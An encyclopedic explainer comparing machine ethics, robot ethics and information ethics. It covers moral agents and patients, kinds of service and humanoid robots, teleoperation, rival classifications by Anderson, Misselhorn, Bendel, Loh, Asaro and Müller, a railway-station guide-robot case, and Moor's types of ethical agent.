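# Machine ethics and robot ethics: how the fields differ and what humanoid and service robots raise for them

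## Robots in public and the origins of machine ethics

Machine ethics studies whether, how and by which standards machines can and should make morally relevant decisions. Robot ethics, or roboethics, is the ethics of designing, using and treating robots. Both fields took shape in the 2000s, when most robots were still in factories. Robots now also clean railway stations, guide museum visitors and carry parcels along pavements, and most of the people around them have had no training and did not choose to deal with a robot.

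### Moral agents and moral patients

Ethics is the branch of philosophy that studies morality, the norms and values by which people judge conduct right or wrong. It commonly distinguishes moral agents, who can act rightly or wrongly, from moral patients, whom others can wrong. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2011) defines moral agents as all entities that can in principle be the source of moral action, and moral patients as all entities that can in principle receive it.

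Most adults are both moral agents, who can do wrong, and moral patients, who can be wronged. A newborn child is only a patient because it cannot yet do wrong, and many philosophers say the same of animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* likewise distinguishes the class of beings who can recognise moral claims from the class of beings who can suffer moral wrongs. A patient must also matter for its own sake, which is how the same encyclopedia's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines moral status. Someone who scratches a parked car wrongs its owner but not the car. According to *moral status*, this is because a car has no interests, so nothing can go well or badly for it. Whether a robot is an agent and whether it is a patient are therefore separate questions, and a robot that cannot suffer might still be an agent of some kind.

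### Kinds of robot

The International Organization for Standardization's draft of a new robotics vocabulary (ISO, 2025) defines a robot as a programmed, powered mechanism with a degree of autonomy that travels, handles objects or positions them. An industrial robot is a reprogrammable manipulator with at least three axes, used for automation in an industrial setting, such as a welding arm in a car plant. About 5 million robots work in factories worldwide (The Robot Report, 2026). A service robot performs useful tasks for humans or equipment.

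Until 2021, ISO's definition of a service robot excluded robots used in industrial automation. The current edition does not, and the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, counts a wheeled warehouse carrier as a service robot, as its *Definition Service Robots 2026* explains. For ethics, the older, narrower sense is the useful one: a robot that does useful tasks for people outside industrial production, such as guiding, delivering, cleaning or guarding. *Service robotics* (Decker, Dillmann and colleagues, 2011) contrasts such robots with industrial ones, which work inside safety cages in halls that engineers have arranged around them. Even among the 77,000 commercial service robots sold by the end of 2010, more than half went into defence, rescue, security and farming, where trained people mostly supervised them. But a robot that guides museum visitors or cleans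 a station works among laypeople, in surroundings that nobody can rebuild to suit it.

A social robot is built to interact with people according to social rules. *A survey of socially interactive robots* (2003) applied the label to robots for which social interaction with humans is important. A humanoid robot has a body modelled on the human one. ISO requires a body, head and limbs, and human-like movement, including travel on lower limbs. The IFR, however, can count a torso on wheels as a humanoid, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. It requires a human-like appearance and autonomous operation in an environment designed for humans.

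"Service" describes a robot's job, "social" its dealings with people and "humanoid" its shape, so more than one label can apply to the same robot. A talking, column-shaped museum guide on wheels is a service robot and a social robot but not a humanoid. In *Human–Robot Interaction*, Bartneck, Belpaeme and colleagues (2024) use the example of ASIMO, Honda's walking humanoid. When ASIMO climbs the stairs of a house, it has to manage only its own body and the physical surroundings. When it brings coffee to a group of office workers, it must also handle the social situation, so it is a humanoid, social and service robot at once.

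### Autonomy and remote control

ISO defines a robot's autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks based on its current state and sensing, without human intervention. In robotics, the word "autonomous" does not imply free will. The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson contrast an ordinary vacuum cleaner, which a person steers around the room, with a Roomba, which moves around and cleans by itself. In *Machine Ethics*, they call the Roomba "more or less" autonomous.

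In teleoperation, a person remotely controls all or part of what a robot does. Bomb disposal is the standard example. What ISO terms semi-autonomous mode falls between teleoperation and full autonomy. A program and a person determine the motion together, and either can override the other. For instance, the person may take over the steering, or the program may stop the robot from driving into an obstacle. Researchers on human–robot interaction therefore treat autonomy as a matter of degree. *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* reports that the predominant measure is how far a robot operates without continuous supervision or intervention. Even highly autonomous robots usually have someone watching. In *Machine Ethics*, an introduction to a journal issue on the subject, Winfield, Michael and colleagues prefer the term "supervised autonomy", meaning that the machine makes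 the low-level decisions while a person monitors it and intervenes if necessary.

Under ISO's definitions, a manipulator that a person controls entirely from a distance is a "robotic device", not a robot. IFR's *service robots* states that the IFR nevertheless includes some fully teleoperated systems in its count, so readers cannot tell from a sales figure for service robots how many of them act by themselves.

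### Early history

The idea of moral rules for robots comes from fiction. In the short story "Runaround" (1942), Isaac Asimov set out three Laws of Robotics. A robot must not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the others. Many of Asimov's plots depend on situations in which these rules conflict or produce absurd results. Winfield and colleagues remark that nobody has seriously proposed running real robots on the three laws. But the idea survived that a robot might have a duty to step in to prevent harm, beyond being safely built.

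The science writer M. Mitchell Waldrop used the term "machine ethics" in a 1987 article for *AI Magazine*. He argued that intelligent machines will embody values whether or not their programmers intend it, and suggested that people might need a theory and practice of machine ethics in the spirit of Asimov's laws. Few people pursued the suggestion for over a decade.

In "Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent" (2000), Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser asked how anyone could tell whether a machine had become a moral agent. They considered a moral version of the Turing test, Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether an interrogator can tell its answers from a person's. In the comparative variant, an interrogator sees pairs of morally significant actions, one by a human and one by a machine, and says which is less moral. The machine passes if the interrogator picks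 the human's action more often. Allen and his co-authors acknowledged that outdoing people may be too low a bar, since people often behave badly, and that the public would probably forgive a harmful decision less readily in a machine than in a person.

Roboethics began separately, among roboticists. The Italian engineer Gianmarco Veruggio brought together engineers, philosophers and others for the first symposium under that name in Sanremo in 2004. Open Roboethics' *A Short Glossary of Terms and Concepts in Human-Robot Interaction and Robotics* reproduces a definition of roboethics as the human ethics of those who design, make and use robots, which explicitly excludes the ethics of the robots themselves.

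The two lines of work appeared in different journals. In 2006 the *International Review of Information Ethics* published Veruggio and Fiorella Operto's programme for roboethics, while *IEEE Intelligent Systems* published James Moor's paper on the nature of machine ethics and Thomas Powers's on the prospects of a Kantian machine. The later anthology *Machine ethics and robot ethics* reprints these papers in separate parts, though it places an essay on the moral competence of social robots under robot ethics. Authors still disagree about where one field ends and the other begins.

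Two books then became the standard references for machine ethics. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's *Moral Machines* (2009) argued that conventional product safety is not enough for people to trust versatile machines that operate far from their designers. Such a machine must consider the harm its actions could cause when choosing what to do, even if words like "knowledge" describe it only metaphorically. Winfield and colleagues credit this book with coining "artificial moral agent", meaning a robot or program built to take moral considerations into account when it acts, but the phrase already appeared in the title of the 2000 paper.

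Anderson and Anderson's anthology followed in 2011 and opened by distinguishing ethics for machines from ethics for the people who use them. The first approach gives the machine ethical principles, or a procedure for finding them, so that it can resolve dilemmas through its own decisions. The second treats the machine as a tool and makes humans wholly responsible for using it ethically. The editors argued that the first approach is useful because people want to hand over dangerous or unpleasant work entirely, and a human who must supervise every movement has handed over very little. They also showed that even a very simple robot can raise problems of paternalism and privacy. In a demonstration video, a robot that gives reminders asks a woman to show it her empty pillbox and then lectures her about her medication, while a relative watches over the internet. Nothing in the video indicates that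 she knows the relative is watching.

When Winfield and colleagues later reviewed the field, they found only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, all with very limited ethics and in constrained laboratory settings. The robots that companies were selling for use in public during this time came from a different line of development.

### Public robots in late 2026

The best current figures come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). Suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than the year before, according to the federation's release of 30 September, Notimérica's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*. Transport and logistics led with 117,500 units, ahead of hospitality and professional cleaning. The figures cover a sample of 238 suppliers and are not extrapolated to the whole industry. The federation strongly discourages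 comparing its yearly reports with one another.

Only some of these machines ever meet the public. The logistics total includes robots in warehouses and factories, where every person who crosses their path has had training. The IFR's own classes show where the others work:

- hospitals, hotels and restaurants, where robots carry goods among guests and visitors;
- streets, where they deliver parcels and other orders to the door;
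- museums, shops and hotel receptions, where they give information or lead the way;
- offices, public buildings and pavements, where they clean the floor.

Security robots also patrol some sites. Most robots in the hospitality group are used for guidance, information or telepresence, which lets a person attend an event remotely.

Humanoids attract a lot of attention given how few are sold. Informationsdienst Wissenschaft's *World Robotics Service Robots 2026* (2026) reports that the IFR counted their sales for the first time this year and gave them their own chapter in its yearbook. The IFR counted about 7,000 full-size machines, taller than 140 centimetres, for 2025. The release says they are intended for commercial and professional uses beyond research and entertainment. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, told Reuters that many did no productive work, because research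 institutions had bought them or companies were using them to generate training data for AI. Both statements can be true, since buyers may not use the machines as sellers intend, but Bieller's is the better guide to what the machines actually do. Carmakers are among the keenest early customers, but their pilots use only single-digit or at most double-digit numbers of humanoids per plant. Bank of America forecasts shipments of 90,000 humanoids in 2026, roughly thirteen times the 2025 figure. For now, travellers are far more likely to meet a cleaning machine on wheels than a walking humanoid.

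Humanoid robots tend to appear in public before there are rules for them. IEEE RAS's *Robots in Society, Business and Culture* (2026), a monthly review from the robotics society of the engineering association IEEE, describes several cases from May. A humanoid named Stewie reportedly flew from Las Vegas to Dallas in a passenger seat its owner had paid for. Within days, Southwest Airlines barred human-like and animal-like robots from its cabins and checked baggage, citing their lithium-ion batteries. In Seoul, a humanoid named Gabi became an honorary Buddhist monk and received a certificate that lists its date of manufacture instead of a birth date.

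It is harder to establish how far these machines act without an operator. The IFR's release describes most humanoid applications as still specialised and often requiring teleoperation, but gives no figure for how often. This is in tension with the federation's own criterion that a humanoid must operate autonomously. Neo, a home humanoid that 1X sells for US$20,000, combines autonomy and teleoperation. It has a built-in AI system, but for tricky tasks an employee in a virtual reality headset takes over and sees whatever the robot sees in the customer's house. *Humanoid home robots are on the market* (Sandoval, 2026) also reports that 1X has since announced an update meant to reduce this human involvement. Onlookers can rarely tell whether a robot is acting autonomously. During a livestream in May of Figure's humanoids sorting packages, many viewers suspected hidden operators, and the company's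 chief executive had to address the suspicion in an interview.

Some robots now use language models, the programs behind chatbots, for conversation and movement. Visitors can ask these guide robots questions in any wording, whereas older guides matched keywords to prepared answers. Related models that also process camera images can turn an instruction into a sequence of steps or directly into motor commands, as Google DeepMind showed with its RT-2 system in 2023. So far, robots seem to have gained less in independence than in fluency. The IFR says advances in AI, sensors and control have led to impressive pilot projects, but it still reports frequent teleoperation. Sandoval expects language models to improve humanoids but thinks dexterity and autonomy will take years of research.

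Language models nonetheless matter to machine ethics because they let a robot say things its designers could not have checked in advance. Anderson and Anderson compared a cash dispenser, whose possible actions designers can list beforehand and make safe one by one, with a care robot that will face situations nobody foresaw. A talking guide with a fixed stock of answers was close to the cash dispenser. A guide with a language model can address a child or a frightened traveller in sentences its makers never wrote.

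## Machine ethics, robot ethics and information ethics compared

The names "machine ethics", "robot ethics" and "information ethics" follow different principles, so the three fields are not neighbouring subjects in the way that medical ethics and business ethics are. "Robot" and "information" name kinds of things that people deal with, while "machine ethics", as most people in the field use the phrase, is about judging the machine's own conduct. One incident can therefore belong to all three fields, which explains much of the disagreement about their boundaries.

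### Whose conduct, and what kind of thing

Two questions sort most of the literature. Whose conduct is someone judging? And what kind of thing does that conduct involve?

| Field | Whose conduct | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | The machine's own | Machines that act without a person steering them, with or without a body |
| Robot ethics | Mostly that of people who design, buy, use or meet robots; some authors add the robot's own | Robots |
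| Information ethics | People's | Information, information technology and digital media |
| Technology ethics | People's | Technology of any kind, from vehicles to nuclear power |
| AI ethics | People's and the systems' own | AI systems, with or without a body |

Machine ethics covers a chatbot that gives medical advice, but robot ethics does not, because the chatbot has no body. Replacing forty workers with a welding arm raises questions for robot ethics but few for machine ethics, since the arm follows a fixed script and makes no decisions.

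The reminder robot in Anderson and Anderson's demonstration video raises questions for several fields. The robot promises to tell its owner when her favourite programme is on, and one question about its conduct is whether it should keep that promise when something more important comes up. A relative also watches her over the internet. Whether the relative should do so is a question about a person's conduct, and information ethics covers it too because it involves a video feed. Later the woman has guests and sends the robot away. It answers "You don't love me anymore" and slinks off. The editors object that the line leads her to expect a loving relationship, which the machine cannot offer. Which field this case belongs to depends on whether one attributes the fault to the robot's behaviour or to the person who wrote the line.

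### Rival classifications

Anderson and Anderson separate ethics for machines from ethics for their users, which they regard as another domain of applied ethics. In their anthology, Susan Leigh Anderson distinguishes two ways of making a machine behave ethically. A designer may follow an ethical principle and build limits into the machine, as when a bank programs its cash dispenser not to cheat customers. Alternatively, the designer may give the machine the principle itself, or a procedure for learning one, which the machine then uses to work out what to do. Anderson considers this second kind of machine the field's ultimate goal. She argues that, to be accepted as ethical, a machine must be able to justify its behaviour in plain language by citing the principle it used. Some contributors to the anthology, including Bruce McLaren, reject the goal because they are uneasy about letting machines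 make ethical decisions.

The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn distinguishes artificial morality from machine ethics. She uses "artificial morality" for the effort to build moral machines, a branch of AI research on whether and how artificial systems can have moral capacities. Machine ethics, for her, is the branch of ethics that examines this effort. Its conceptual part covers what moral agency is and whether a machine could have it. Its normative part has a narrow and a wide sense. The narrow sense concerns which moral standards engineers should implement. These could be rules of duty, the calculation of consequences, judgment from case to case, or perhaps something new, since existing theories were made for human social life. The wide sense concerns whether artificial morality is a good thing at all, which decisions people should never hand over to machines, and how such machines would change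 society.

An engineer who programs a delivery robot to give way to wheelchairs on a crowded pavement is doing artificial morality. A colleague who asks whether the robot should always give way, or only when the delay is small, is doing machine ethics in the narrow sense. A city councillor who asks whether a robot should make such decisions is doing machine ethics in the wide sense. The wide sense covers much of what other authors call robot ethics, but only where the machine has, or might get, moral capacities. A plain floor-cleaning robot also raises questions about jobs and cameras, but under Misselhorn's definition, those belong to other fields.

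Other researchers use "machine ethics" to cover building the machines as well as reflecting on them, so the field has a philosophical type and an engineering type. Philosophers ask what computer systems ought to do and which ones people ought to build, while engineers explore what kind of morality they can implement. Philosophers can debate a machine that is impossible to build, and engineers can build one before anyone has shown a need for it.

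Joint projects between engineers and philosophers go wrong when one side dominates. Engineers tend to reduce moral problems to what a program can handle. When Suzanne Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed 50 implementations of machine ethics in 2020, 28 used deontology (the ethics of duties), consequentialism (the ethics of outcomes) or a mixture. Duties translate easily into if-then statements, and outcomes into numerical scores that a learning program maximises. This makes the theories convenient to program but doesn't show that they are correct. Philosophers may declare that a machine cannot be moral because it lacks consciousness or autonomy, without defining the missing property precisely enough for an engineer to know what to build or test.

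#### Bendel and Loh on applied ethics

In Telepolis' *Service Robots in Public Spaces* (2017), Oliver Bendel, who works on machine ethics at a Swiss business school, describes machine ethics as the counterpart of human ethics and a new "main ethics". He denies that it is one of the special fields of applied ethics, each of which has a definable subject area. Human ethics studies the morality of people, and machine ethics studies the morality of machines, in particular partially or fully autonomous ones such as chatbots, drones and self-driving cars. Bendel admits that the idea of machine morality is controversial, but he defends it on the grounds that such systems have to make more and more morally relevant decisions and that designers can give explicit moral reasons for these decisions.

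In Bendel's scheme, robot ethics may be either the part of machine ethics that deals with robots or a field that belongs with information ethics and technology ethics. In *Soziale Roboter aus ethischer Sicht*, a later chapter on social robots, Bendel and Kreis add that some authors use the name for the study of robots' moral status, above all their possible rights, and others for the study of the consequences of using robots. They treat "moral machine" as a technical term, like "artificial intelligence". It implies only that engineers try to reproduce some aspects of human morality, not that the machine is moral in the way a person is.

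The philosopher Janina Loh disagrees with Bendel's ranking. In *Roboterethik* (2019), Loh classifies machine ethics as a branch of applied ethics and robot ethics as a branch of machine ethics, because all robots are machines but not all machines are robots. Loh starts from the traditional view that only human beings act in the full sense, guided by intentions, norms and reasons, so ethics is about human conduct. Some branches of applied ethics cover areas of human life, such as war, medicine or business. Others cover people's dealings with non-humans, such as animals, plants or the environment, and Loh places machine ethics and robot ethics among these. Loh objects that Bendel accepts the traditional view of ethics but still ranks machine ethics alongside human ethics.

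The complaint has some merit, although Bendel could reply that he is only drawing a parallel between two objects of study, not claiming that people and machines are equal. Loh's comparison with animal ethics works well for the question of how people may treat robots, but less well for the question of which rules a robot should follow, because dog breeders don't have to choose a moral theory for their animals.

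Loh also had to defend the field against academic philosophers who argued that it had no subject because ethics deals only with human action. Loh replied that people already count animals, landscapes, houses and cars among the things that moral action affects. Even if robots can never act morally, somebody has to work out what value they have, and ethics is the obvious discipline for that.

Loh's 2017 article *Roboterethik* divides robot ethics into the study of robots as moral agents and the study of robots as moral patients. Loh uses "patient" more broadly than most authors, to cover anything with moral value, including things that are valuable only as a means. The second area therefore includes company codes of ethics, the use of robots in therapy and who is responsible for an accident. Loh's 2019 book of the same title adds a third area for approaches that reject the division between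 agents and patients.

#### Asaro's three senses

In a 2006 essay, "What should we want from a robot ethic?", the philosopher Peter Asaro pointed out that the ethics of robotics can mean at least three things: the ethical systems that engineers build into robots, the ethics of the people who design and use robots, and the ethics of how people treat robots. Asaro wanted one field to cover all three, including the built-in ethical systems that Veruggio's roboethics leaves out. He saw robots as parts of larger systems of people and technology, so he thought it made little sense to study the program without the people around it. For questions of responsibility, he preferred legal theory to moral theory because the practical aims were to stop robots from doing harm and people from escaping blame.

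#### Müller's objects and subjects

The 2020 version of Vincent Müller's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, groups topics by whether they concern AI systems as objects, meaning tools that people make and use, or as subjects. The first group includes privacy, manipulation, bias, employment and human–robot interaction. The second includes machine ethics and artificial moral agency.

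Müller doubted that "machine ethics" is one consistent notion. Its weaker versions require no reflection and sometimes not even action, so we would not normally say that a machine meeting them had an ethics. The stronger versions require real moral agents, and such machines may not exist yet. He also called it dubious to infer that machines need an ethics of their own because they act in ethically relevant ways. For example, a lift that traps its passengers does something ethically relevant, but it needs to be repaired rather than given an ethics.

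The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, revised in early 2026, replaces this doubt with a distinction between two senses of machine ethics. The thin sense, which requires only that a machine have ethical effects, is now identical to the "ethics of design", which Müller says is the more common term. The demanding sense leads back to the debate about moral agents and patients. Müller adds that authors confuse the two senses less often than they used to.

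The division makes the vocabulary clearer, but it leaves out Susan Leigh Anderson's distinction between machines like the cash dispenser and machines that reason from a principle. People design both, but only the second kind has to work out an answer for itself. Such a machine does more than have ethical effects, though it need not be conscious or responsible for anything. Most work on moral machines aims at this kind, which falls between Müller's thin and demanding senses, so a separate name for the field is still useful.

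### Two meanings of information ethics

In the German-speaking debate, information ethics is an applied field. The Telepolis article defines its subject as the morality of the information society, meaning how people behave, and should behave, when they offer or use information technology and digital media. It includes computer ethics, network ethics and the ethics of new media. Bendel puts it at the centre of applied ethics because information systems have spread into every other area, and medical and business ethicists can no longer avoid them. Rafael Capurro, the philosopher who founded the International Center for Information Ethics in 1999, also recognised a broader sense covering information and communication in general, including printed books and conversation.

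One of the field's concepts is informational autonomy, which Bendel defines as people's ability to get information for themselves, decide how their own statements and pictures spread, and inspect and correct the data about themselves. This is wider than the right to informational self-determination, which concerns control over personal data and which Germany's Constitutional Court derived from the constitution in a 1983 case about the census. Bendel and Kreis apply informational autonomy to social robots. In their example, a robot tells its user that it is only a machine, that it may be connected to a cloud, and that employees may read and evaluate the conversation afterwards. The user can then decide what to keep private.

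Information ethics is also the name of a general moral theory that Luciano Floridi began to publish in the late 1990s. It covers everything that exists, not only media and data. Floridi argues that anything can be described as an informational object, a bundle of data with a certain structure, and that every such object has some minimal worth simply because it exists. He calls the totality of these objects the infosphere. The theory treats "entropy" as bad, by which he means the destruction or corruption of informational objects, not the quantity physicists measure. His principles forbid causing entropy and call for preventing and removing it and, beyond that, for helping informational objects to flourish.

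Floridi's theory starts from whatever an action affects, as environmental ethics does, but it also includes artefacts. On this view, an old chair has a claim not to be smashed, although almost any human interest overrides it. In 2004 the philosopher Kenneth Einar Himma objected that Floridi had given no adequate reason why being an informational object should give anything moral value. The objection is serious, because most people who regret the destruction of a chair can explain their regret by the owner's loss or the work that went into making it. Readers need to know which meaning of "information ethics" an author intends. A data protection officer who looks up the term wants Bendel's or Capurro's field, and would find little in Floridi's four principles about how long to keep a recording.

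### AI ethics and AI alignment

AI ethics is broader than machine ethics, which is the part of it that deals with the conduct of the systems themselves. AI ethics also covers, for example, whether an employer may use a program to reject job applicants, which is a question about the employer. AI alignment is the technical effort to make AI systems act on the goals and values that people intend them to have. The revised Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats alignment as another name for technical AI safety and describes it as closely related to AI ethics but not identical to it. Alignment overlaps considerably with machine ethics, since both try to shape the values a system acts on before anyone uses it, and some authors now write "alignment" where others would write "machine ethics" in the thin sense. But a shop's chatbot that pushes expensive loans on confused customers may be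 perfectly aligned with the wishes of the shop's owner and still act wrongly by the standards of machine ethics. Alignment researchers face the same problem when they ask whose values a system should follow, which is an ethical question.

### A guide robot in a railway station

Suppose a railway company puts a humanoid guide robot in the main hall of a large station. It has cameras and microphones, answers questions with the help of a language model and walks travellers to their platforms. When it cannot cope, an employee in a control room takes over and speaks through it. The robot raises at least eight questions:

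1. What should it say to a child who has lost her father?
2. It has promised to wait for one traveller. Should it break the promise to help another who has fallen?
3. Who may see the video from its cameras?
4. Must travellers be able to tell when an employee is speaking through it?
5. May a bored teenager kick it?
6. May it act hurt when a traveller walks off in the middle of a sentence?
7. Should the company have bought it, or hired more staff?
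8. Who is to blame if it leads a blind traveller to the wrong platform?

None of the authors discusses this robot, so the answers below follow from their definitions and examples. "Outside" means outside machine ethics as Misselhorn defines it.

| Question | Anderson and Anderson | Misselhorn | Bendel | Loh | Asaro | Müller, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lost child | Ethics for machines | Narrow sense | Machine ethics | Robot as agent, if it can be one | Ethics built into robots | Subject |
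| 2. Promise | Ethics for machines | Narrow sense | Machine ethics | Robot as agent, if it can be one | Ethics built into robots | Subject |
| 3. Video | Ethics for users | Outside, unless the robot decides | Information ethics | Robot as patient | Design and use | Object |
| 4. Hidden employee | Ethics for users | Outside | Information or robot ethics | Robot as patient | Design and use | Object |
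| 5. Kicking | Ethics for users | Wide sense | Robot ethics | Robot as patient | Treatment of robots | Subject |
| 6. Acting hurt | Ethics for machines | Narrow sense | Robot or machine ethics | Robot as patient | Design and use | Object |
| 7. Purchase | Ethics for users | Wide sense | Robot or technology ethics | Robot as patient | Design and use | Object |
| 8. Blame | Ethics for users | Wide sense | Robot ethics | Either | All three | Subject |

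There is most agreement about the lost child and the broken promise, because everyone has a category for the robot's own conduct and both questions belong in it. But Loh concluded in 2017 that nearly all current questions about service robots concern robots as bearers of value, because no existing machine is a moral agent in more than a weak sense. On that view, the child's question is one for the people who decide what the robot will say. Müller's revised entry leads to the same conclusion if we treat the robot's answer as a matter of design.

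The authors disagree most about kicking the robot, partly because they use the word "object" differently. Müller uses it to mean a tool, and his 2020 entry discusses robot rights in the part on AI systems as subjects. Loh uses it to mean something that people can treat well or badly, and so puts the same question under robots as objects. A reader who misses this difference will think they disagree about the robot. There is also a real disagreement. Bendel and Kreis hold that a robot is not an object of morality at all, so a kick can wrong its owner or coarsen the person who kicks but cannot wrong the machine. Floridi's theory implies that damaging the robot, or a ticket machine, is bad in itself, if only slightly.

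The video can raise a question of machine ethics, though it looks like a plain case for information ethics. In discussing care for the elderly, Misselhorn says a system's own moral decisions include whether to monitor someone constantly and what to do with the data. If the guide robot itself decides when to send pictures to the security office, its programmer faces a question of machine ethics, but if the company stores everything, only the company's conduct is in question. Anderson and Anderson do not keep strictly to their own division here, since they list a relative watching via the internet among the problems with the reminder robot's behaviour.

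A robot that acts hurt raises questions in both robot ethics and machine ethics. Bendel and Kreis use robot ethics to examine whether the manufacturer intended a deception, what purpose it serves, and how old or how willing the deceived person is. They use machine ethics to work out how to prevent the deception, for instance by having the robot point out that it is a machine.

### What depends on the classification

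The dispute between Bendel and Loh over applied ethics doesn't change any of the eight answers. For example, a child needs the same help whether machine ethics is a "main ethics" or a branch of another field. It matters, if at all, to universities, which decide who teaches the subject and to whom. Loh reported in 2019 that robot ethics was not yet a generally recognised discipline in German-language academic philosophy, and that future roboticists there had no compulsory ethics courses.

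Whose conduct is being judged matters more in practice, because it determines who can fix a problem. Programmers can make the robot call a member of staff whenever a child says she is lost, but the company needs a rule for employees about who may open the video archive. Programming also cannot settle whether the station needed a robot, because the company has already bought it by the time anyone asks what it should say. A company that commissions a study of machine ethics in the narrow sense may get good answers about the child and the promise without ever considering whether it should have bought the robot. Critics of corporate AI ethics call such a study "ethics washing" when it mainly serves to make the project look respectable.

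Asaro's advice to treat the three senses together therefore suits a public robot better than any strict division of labour, most clearly because an employee in the control room can take over from the program. If the employee takes over while the robot is talking to the lost child, the child hears the same voice from the same body, but the program's rules no longer determine what the robot says. From then on, the company depends on the instructions it has given the employee.

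## Robots as moral agents and moral patients

Loh holds that no existing machine is a moral agent in more than a weak sense, which assumes that moral agency has weaker and stronger senses. The philosopher James Moor published the most influential list of these senses in 2006. Wallach and Allen later described them using two scales instead of a list.

### Moor's four types

Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* begins with the weakest kind of ethical agent, the ethical impact agent, whose actions have ethical consequences whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch qualifies if it helps its owner arrive on time. Robot camel jockeys in Qatar also qualify because they reduced the exploitation of the children who used to ride the camels, although nothing in the robots' design has to do with children.

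An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. For example, aircraft have devices that warn pilots when the ground is near, and a cash dispenser checks the account before it pays out. Moor calls this a kind of built-in virtue, and he thinks machines can also have built-in vices, such as when a virus makes a computer send spam.

An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out a reasonable answer when principles conflict. It acts on ethical principles, not merely in accordance with them. Asimov's fictional robots are explicit ethical agents because they consult their three laws before acting. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity of mental states to be about something). Normal adult humans are the standard example.

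Moor recommended that researchers aim for explicit agents, since implicit agents were too modest a goal and full agents might never exist. In 2009 he still considered sophisticated explicit agents a future development. He wanted to test them area by area, mainly by asking the machine to justify its decisions. He thought this would be more convincing than just comparing its decisions with human ones, because people often disagree about ethics.

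The line between implicit and explicit agents is less firm than the list suggests. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, an earlier version of the argument, Moor (2007) allowed that an explicit agent might only act as if it had general principles, and wrote that the difference between the two kinds of agent may sometimes be a matter of degree. Neither remark appears in the 2009 version, but both matter for machines that can talk fluently about ethics.

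### Autonomy and ethical sensitivity

Wallach and Allen place machines on two scales, autonomy and ethical sensitivity. According to Yale Scientific, a student magazine that interviewed Wallach, autonomy is what a technology has the power to do, and ethical sensitivity is which inputs it can use to make decisions. A hammer has neither. A child safety lock has no autonomy but a little ethical sensitivity, which its designer built in. An autopilot has a lot of autonomy and hardly any ethical sensitivity. MedEthEx, a program that gives advice on dilemmas in medical ethics, is the reverse, because it weighs duties towards a patient but can only display the result.

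Wallach and Allen use the term operational morality for the lower end of both scales. At this stage, the designers have foreseen the situations and chosen the machine's responses, so the moral quality of its behaviour comes from them. *From Asimov’s laws to real world challenges* presents this stage as an extension of the engineer's ordinary concern with safety. Functional morality, which lies between this stage and full moral agency, begins when the machine itself can assess moral challenges and respond to them.

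The magazine's other example is a thermostat, which is sensitive to temperature and can turn on a furnace autonomously. This example makes the scale of ethical sensitivity less clear, because temperature is not usually a moral matter. On a stricter reading, a thermostat has ethical sensitivity only if its designers made it respond to something because that thing matters morally, such as whether a nursery is warm enough for a baby.

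### Four machines on both schemes

The placings below apply these definitions to four machines that people might meet at home, in a shop or on the street.

| Machine | Moor's type | Autonomy | Ethical sensitivity | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor that holds a sliding door open while someone stands in it | Implicit | Very low | Low, and all of it the designer's | Is it an agent at all? |
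| Vacuum robot | Impact; implicit in its safety stops | Moderate, for one task | Very low | Would a rule to spare insects make it explicit? |
| Delivery robot | Implicit | High along its route | Low to moderate | Is weighing a delay against someone's convenience a moral judgement? |
| Humanoid run by a language model | Implicit or explicit | Depends on how much an operator does | High in speech, uncertain in action | Do its stated reasons produce its behaviour? |

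The dispute over the door sensor is about the word "agent". *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency* (Wandmacher, 2016) argues against Moor that the "weaker" ethical agents are not agents at all. Misselhorn also doubts that the first two types should be called agents, since their moral qualities come entirely from their design or use. This seems right for the sensor, because an engineer can explain everything it does by describing a beam of light and a switch, and calling it an agent adds nothing to that explanation.

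An ordinary vacuum robot will suck up a ladybird. Researchers have tried to give a prototype an ethics module that takes animals' lives into account, and Misselhorn uses this example to show that an artificial moral agent need not be sophisticated. Moor's definition of an explicit agent is harder to satisfy. A single rule to stop for ladybirds resembles a cash dispenser's check on a customer's account. The robot would come closer to explicit agency if it had to decide what to do about a wasp in the home of someone allergic to wasp stings.

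A delivery robot that stops for every obstacle responds to a wheelchair user as it would to a lamp post. Another robot might recognise wheelchairs and compare the delay to its parcel with the trouble of making someone reverse along the pavement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the use of formal methods to estimate utility as an example of explicit agency, so the second robot might qualify by that standard. Moor's own description of explicit agency also requires general principles that the robot can adjust to new cases, such as an ambulance crew blocking its way.

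The humanoid is the hardest to classify. It can explain in good English why a lost child should come before a tourist with a question, so it might do well if someone asked it to justify its decisions, as Moor proposed. But Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, points out that a language model's explanation may not reflect the process that led to its answer. Under Moor's 2007 wording, though, acting as if it had principles could be enough. The humanoid's autonomy is also uncertain. If an employee controls its arms while the model generates its speech, it may be less autonomous than the vacuum robot.

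### The case for functional moral agency

An explicit agent lacks consciousness and free will, so anyone who calls it a moral agent has to explain why it can do without them. In the more radical of the two best-known explanations, Floridi and Sanders argue that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction at which an observer describes it, meaning the set of features the observer takes into account. A traveller may describe a station's guide robot by what it says, where it goes and whom it stops for, while an engineer also includes its program. Each description suits certain purposes, and neither is the only correct one.

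At a given level of abstraction, an agent has to meet three conditions:

- It is interactive, so it and its surroundings can act on each other.
- It is autonomous, so it can change its state without an outside trigger.
- It is adaptable, so its interactions can change the rules by which it changes its state.

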